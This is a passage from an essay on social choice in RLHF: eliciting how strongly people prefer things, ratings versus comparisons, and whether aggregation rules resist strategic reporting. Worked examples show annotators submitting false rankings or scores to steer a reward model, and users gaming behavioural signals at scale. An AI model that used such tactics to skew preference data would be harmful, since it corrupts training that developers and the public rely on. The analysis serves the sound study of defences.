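Developers can also try to infer strength of preference from better-designed choices, but each method relies on assumptions about people's utilities. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that utilities are linear in a response's features, that every person's vector of weights has length 1, and that the developer can ask people to compare responses that differ in any direction. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest total utility.

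The assumption about length supplies what the comparisons lack, which is information about how much each person cares overall. Suppose there are two features, and each question asks about a change in a random direction. The developer draws an arrow of length 1 in that direction if the person likes the change and in the opposite direction if she doesn't. Each person's arrows average to one that points along her weights and has a length of 2/π, or about 0.64. The average over everyone is therefore 0.64 times the population's average weights, which determine total utility. But giving each person's average arrow the same length is justified only by the model's assumption that everybody cares equally overall.

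If each person answers only one comparison, the answers don't show how unequally people fare. Suppose the two features are the axes of a map. In one population, half the people have weights pointing east and half have weights pointing west. In another, half point north and half point south. Every question splits both populations evenly, because people with opposite weights give opposite answers. Yet a response one unit to the east has a utility of 1 for half of the first population and −1 for the other half, while its utility is 0 for everyone in the second.

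A developer can distinguish these populations by asking each person two questions, one about a change to the north-east and one about a change to the south-east. Everyone in the first population gives the same answer to both questions, while everyone in the second gives two different answers. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person recover the whole distribution of preferences if the developer records which answers came from the same person. The developer could then choose a response that limits inequality, or one that maximises the product of utilities.

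A single graded comparison, in which people also say whether their preference is strong, provides just as much information. Ge and colleagues report that many preference datasets already include such grades. In their model, however, "strong" must mean a gap of the same size for everyone, so the method has the same problem as median grading.

Developers could also ask people to pick the best of three responses. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across the population, so that liking one response can predict liking another. They prove that one can recover these correlations from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise ones. Suppose responses A, B and C have the same average utility. People then split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations. But if each person values A and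 B almost equally, C wins about half of the three-way choices, whereas it wins a third if the three utilities are uncorrelated and equally spread out.

Such correlations help a developer predict what an individual will like. They are weaker evidence of how much she cares, because choices among three responses reveal the scale of her utilities no better than choices between two. In this model, information about intensity comes from the assumption that utilities follow a bell curve.

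Developers could also record how long annotators take to choose. Halpern and colleagues note that response times can carry information about the intensity of a preference that the choice alone does not. If people decide faster when they care more, a quick answer suggests a strong preference. But to estimate utility from these times, a developer has to know how decision speed depends on preference strength and separate that effect from the effects of reading speed and the length of the responses.

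Asking each person many questions solves only part of the problem. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used about 40 comparisons per participant to learn how people weigh goals such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and fair access to hearts. They assumed linear utilities, because optimising for less structured preferences can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of goals. Measured by the participants' combined utility, current US policy achieved 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and a policy optimised for that utility achieved 95%. Forty comparisons can reveal one person's trade-offs quite precisely, but the study put people on a common scale by normalising each person's weights, so it did not measure whether one participant cared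 more than another.

### Ratings or comparisons?

Developers rarely ask annotators to score responses out of ten, although scores could capture strength of preference. According to Whitfill and Slocum, earlier researchers avoided numerical feedback because they feared that it would be noisy, poorly calibrated and tiring to give. Their paper cites work from 2011 and 2017 as evidence that annotators often don't know how to put a number on quality, even on a short scale.

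People also use scales differently. Suppose a strict annotator would give response A a 5 and response B a 4, while a generous one would give A a 9 and B an 8. If the first rates only A and the second rates only B, B appears to win 8 to 5, although both prefer A. A comparison avoids this error because each person judges both responses. Asking each person how much more A is worth than B also avoids it, because a habit of scoring everything high or low cancels out. Differences in the size of people's units don't cancel out, so Whitfill and Slocum had to rescale their labellers' amounts.

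Their results are later evidence that the fear of noise was exaggerated, at least for this kind of question. On held-out examples, a model trained on amounts predicted amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. The first model had the advantage of training on the quantity it had to predict, but it could not have done so well if the amounts had been pure noise. This does not show that a stated amount is as reliable as a choice between two responses.

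Random noise is also easier to deal with than systematic differences in how people use numbers. In the opening example, where Z is ahead by 0.30, suppose annotators state their gaps with a random error whose standard deviation is 2, far larger than the gaps. With 1,600 annotators, the average would still be accurate to about 0.05, enough to show that Z is ahead, whereas a million comparisons would show the same 60–40 split for Y. But if the 40% who prefer Z state a tenth of what they feel, their 0.9 becomes 0.09 and Y comes out ahead, however many annotators the developer hires.

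## Do these ways around Arrow survive strategic reporting?

An annotator who knows how the developer will combine the answers can sometimes get a result she likes better by lying about her preferences. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever do better by lying than by telling the truth, whatever the others report.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that hardly any voting rule is strategy-proof. If a rule picks one winner for every possible combination of people's rankings, and at least three alternatives can win, then either one particular person always gets her favourite of those alternatives or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

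This theorem concerns rankings, but Gibbard also proved a more general one that still applies when a developer escapes Arrow's theorem by collecting cardinal utilities. It covers any procedure in which each person chooses an action, such as submitting a ranking, a set of grades or a set of scores, and the actions together determine the outcome. If at least three outcomes are possible and no single person can force whichever one she likes, then someone with certain preferences has no action that is best regardless of what the others do.

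Arrow's independence condition limits only which information may affect the collective ranking of two alternatives. It doesn't rule out strategic voting, though people sometimes describe it that way and treat Arrow's theorem as a result about strategy. Adding utilities on a common scale, for example, satisfies independence but still rewards exaggeration. The confusion arises because Gibbard and Satterthwaite used Arrow's theorem in their proofs about strategy-proof voting rules. Given any such rule, we can build a collective ranking by moving A and B to the top of everyone's list and checking which one wins. That ranking satisfies independence, so Arrow's theorem implies that there is a dictator.

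### Lying about rankings and scores

Suppose three annotators rank four responses ABCD and two rank them BACD. A wins the Borda count with 13 points to B's 12. One of the two who favour B now reports BCDA, moving A from second place to last. A drops to 11 points and B wins with 12. As pairwise comparisons, her report contains two false labels out of the panel's 30, that C is better than A and that D is better than A. Standard reward learning ranks responses as the Borda count does, so the same two labels would also make B its top-ranked response.

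The trick can backfire. If all five annotators rank their favorite's main rival last, three report ACDB and two report BCDA. C then wins with 10 points, although all five prefer both A and B to C.

Scores are just as easy to manipulate. Here three raters honestly score three responses from 0 to 10:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total | Total if rater 1 gives B a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
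| A | 10 | 3 | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 14 |

Rater 1 gets her favourite by pretending that B is worthless. Rater 2 prefers B to A, so if he expects this he should give B a 10 and A a 0, and B then wins by 17 to 16. If everyone learns to use only the ends of the scale, the scores become yes-or-no votes, and the developer no longer learns how strong the raters' preferences are, which is why he wanted scores. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range doesn't help, because rater 1 used the whole range in both her honest and her strategic scores.

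Median grading is harder to manipulate, but annotators can still do it. In the earlier example, B won with "good" while A and C tied on "acceptable". If annotator 1 lowers her grade for B from "good" to "terrible", B's median falls to "poor", and A, her favourite, wins the tie-break against C.

### Medians on a single scale

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking, so it doesn't apply when preferences are single-peaked on a known scale. In that case, a developer can ask for each person's ideal level and choose the median, and nobody can gain by lying.

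In the earlier example of five people with ideal levels of caution from 1 to 5, the median is 3 and Dev's ideal is 4. If he reports 5 or 3, the median stays at 3. If he reports 1 or 2, it falls to 2. He can change the median only by reporting a level below it, which moves it further from his ideal. If the group used the average instead, reporting 5 would raise the result from 3 to 3.2, closer to what he wants.

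Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that if a rule uses only people's reported ideals, treats everyone alike and is strategy-proof, it must take the median of those ideals together with some fixed phantom votes.

The guarantee fails if the developer is wrong about the restriction. In the earlier slider example, the ideals were 1, 3 and 5, and the median, 3, was the last choice of the third person, who hates half-answers. If she reports 1 instead of 5, the median becomes 1, which she prefers to 3.

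When there are several dimensions, taking the median on each one separately remains strategy-proof as long as people's preferences on one dimension don't depend on the others. The economists Kim Border and James Jordan found that if the developer has to allow for people whose ideal level of bluntness depends even slightly on the level of caution, every strategy-proof rule that chooses an option whenever it is everyone's favourite is dictatorial.

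### The price of using lotteries

Maximal lotteries are not strategy-proof. Suppose the three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, and annotator 1 values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0. If she reports her true ranking, the lottery chooses each response with probability one third, and her expected value is about 6.3. If she reports BAC instead, B beats both other responses by two to one and wins for certain, which gives her a value of 9.

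Gibbard showed in 1977 that a rule that uses people's rankings to choose by lottery is strategy-proof only if it is a random mixture of rules that each respond to only one person or can choose only between two fixed alternatives. If the rule must also pick any alternative that everyone ranks first, the only option left is random dictatorship, which draws a person by lot and picks her favourite. Aanund Hylland extended this conclusion to rules that use reported utilities.

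Random dictatorship can treat people alike, but it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite, which she values at 1, all ten value the same second choice at 0.99, and everything else is worth almost nothing to them. Random dictatorship would pick one of the favourites, with a total utility of about 1, although the shared second choice has a total of 9.9. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to prove that no strategy-proof method of RLHF with k annotators can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total.

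### Charging people for their influence

Money offers another escape. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, named after three economists, each person pays for the loss that her participation causes the others.

Suppose the scores in the table are dollar amounts. Without rater 1, the other two would choose C, which is worth $14 to them. If she reports honestly, B wins. B is worth $13 to the others, so she pays the $1 difference and gains a net $8 − $1 = $7. If she lies to get A, which is worth only $9 to the others, she pays $5 and her net gain falls to $5. Reporting honestly is her best choice whatever the others report.

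The calculation assumes that utility is linear in money, so each dollar paid reduces the payer's utility by the same amount. If someone becomes less willing to pay as the bill grows, or can't pay it at all, no single amount of money measures what a response is worth to her, and the guarantee fails. Measuring value in money also favours the rich.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies payments of this general kind to groups that each submit a reward model. If the developer maximises the groups' total reported reward and charges nothing, groups can usually gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. A public consultation, for example, seems very unlikely to charge its participants.

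Developers can also train a neural network to set the payments, penalising it for whatever a participant could gain by lying. This requires searching for the most profitable lie during training, and An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the search may miss it. Lying would then seem less profitable in training than it is, and a participant who searched harder could still gain from it.

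### What strategic annotators can do to RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest annotator can ruin a method that adds up the rewards learned from each annotator. Suppose ten annotators each value accuracy at 1 per unit, and an eleventh cares only about jokes. Nobody cares about length. Response A has 0.99 units of accuracy. Response B has no accuracy, 0.01 units of jokes and 1 unit of length. The eleventh annotator answers as if he valued length at 10 per unit. B now scores 10 and A scores 9.9, so the model gives B, which is nearly worthless to everyone.

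This example works only if one person can claim a stake as large as the other ten people's combined. If the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, A would win easily. People would still gain from smaller lies, however, and a rule that maximises the lowest utility is also vulnerable to misreporting.

One remedy for exaggerated reports is to estimate each annotator's weights separately and take the median weight for each feature. The developer then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. The analysis assumes that a policy can set each feature's average independently of the others, so the best policy pushes each feature to one end of its range and only the sign of the median weight matters. With perfect estimates and an odd number of annotators, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less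 of each feature, and an annotator gains nothing by exaggerating.

With imperfect estimates, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. For text embeddings with 768 features, bringing this factor down to 0.1 takes 76,800 comparisons from each person, far more than anyone is likely to provide.

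Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the method approaches the best total utility as annotators and comparisons increase, but only if the median weight is close to the average. If 60% of people give bluntness a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it 0.9, the average is 0.3 but the median is −0.1. The method then makes the model less blunt, no matter how many annotators there are.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more encouraging conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They prove that if a system faces the same mix of two-way choices in use as in training, its average effect on each person is the same as if it copied a randomly chosen annotator's answer to each one. If an annotator's honest answer is always the response she prefers, she gains nothing by lying, because a false label only makes the system less likely to choose that response over the other.

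If annotators choose inconsistently when they care little, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, an annotator always gains by overstating a preference. Suppose one response in each pair is blunter, and an annotator on a panel of ten prefers it by 1 unit of utility. If she answers honestly, she picks the blunter response 73% of the time and raises the system's chance of choosing it by 2.3 percentage points compared with answering at random. If she picks it every time, she raises the chance by 5 points. She doesn't need to know anything about the other annotators to do this, and the developer can't distinguish her from someone who cares a lot.

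The encouraging half of this result depends on how the developer uses the scores. If a system only picks between two given responses, labellers have no single overall winner to influence. But heavy optimisation pushes the model towards the highest-scoring response, and the false labels in the Borda example then work again.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much total utility random dictatorship would lose, using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In theory the loss has no limit. In the earlier example, where 80% of people prefer Y by 0.1 and 20% prefer Z by 1, random dictatorship picks Y 80% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. But in the four datasets it lost only a limited part of the best achievable total. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which considerations counted in favour of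 an option but differed over how much each one counted.

This is good evidence that the worst cases are unusual, but Wojtowicz and colleagues inferred each person's utilities from her choices, so someone who chose consistently counts as caring more. Neither they nor Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether real annotators lie.

### Who has a reason to lie?

An annotator's motive depends on her role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about some question, or have authority to decide how the system should behave.

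An annotator paid to apply the developer's guidelines has little stake in the resulting policy. The developer can test her with questions whose answers he already knows and end her contract if she does badly, so carelessness is probably a bigger problem than strategic reporting. But these tests don't work on disputed questions, which have no agreed answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that annotators may be ideologically motivated, and points to payment schemes such as the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. To deter strategic reporting, the payment has to be worth more to the annotator than the policy change she hopes to cause.

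Ordinary users are harder to check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and trusting the users who prefer the stronger model's answers. This would catch people who click at random, but not someone who recognises good answers and lies only about the topics he wants to influence.

Strategic reporting is most serious when a developer consults the public, because the participants are there to influence the outcome and can organise. Suppose 510 people rank four responses ABCD and 490 rank them BACD. A leads the Borda count by 20 points, but B wins if 11 of its supporters move A from second place to last. Publishing the voting rule, as Mishra recommends, helps auditors but also helps campaigners work out which false rankings to submit. The safest consultation asks people to choose between two options by majority, or to place themselves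 on a single scale and accept the median, though this gives more power to whoever writes the questions.

A system could infer people's values from their behaviour instead of asking them. This works if they acted before they knew their behaviour would count. Once they know, they can act strategically, just as they can vote strategically. For instance, someone who wants an assistant to hedge less could end every conversation in which it hedges, even when the hedging is useful. Gibbard's general theorem already covers this case because it applies to any actions that determine the outcome, not only votes. Behaving falsely usually requires a greater sacrifice than ticking a false box, since the user has to give up useful answers. This discourages lying much as a payment would, but it is less of a deterrent to people with time to spare and hardly deters someone who can run a thousand automated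 accounts.
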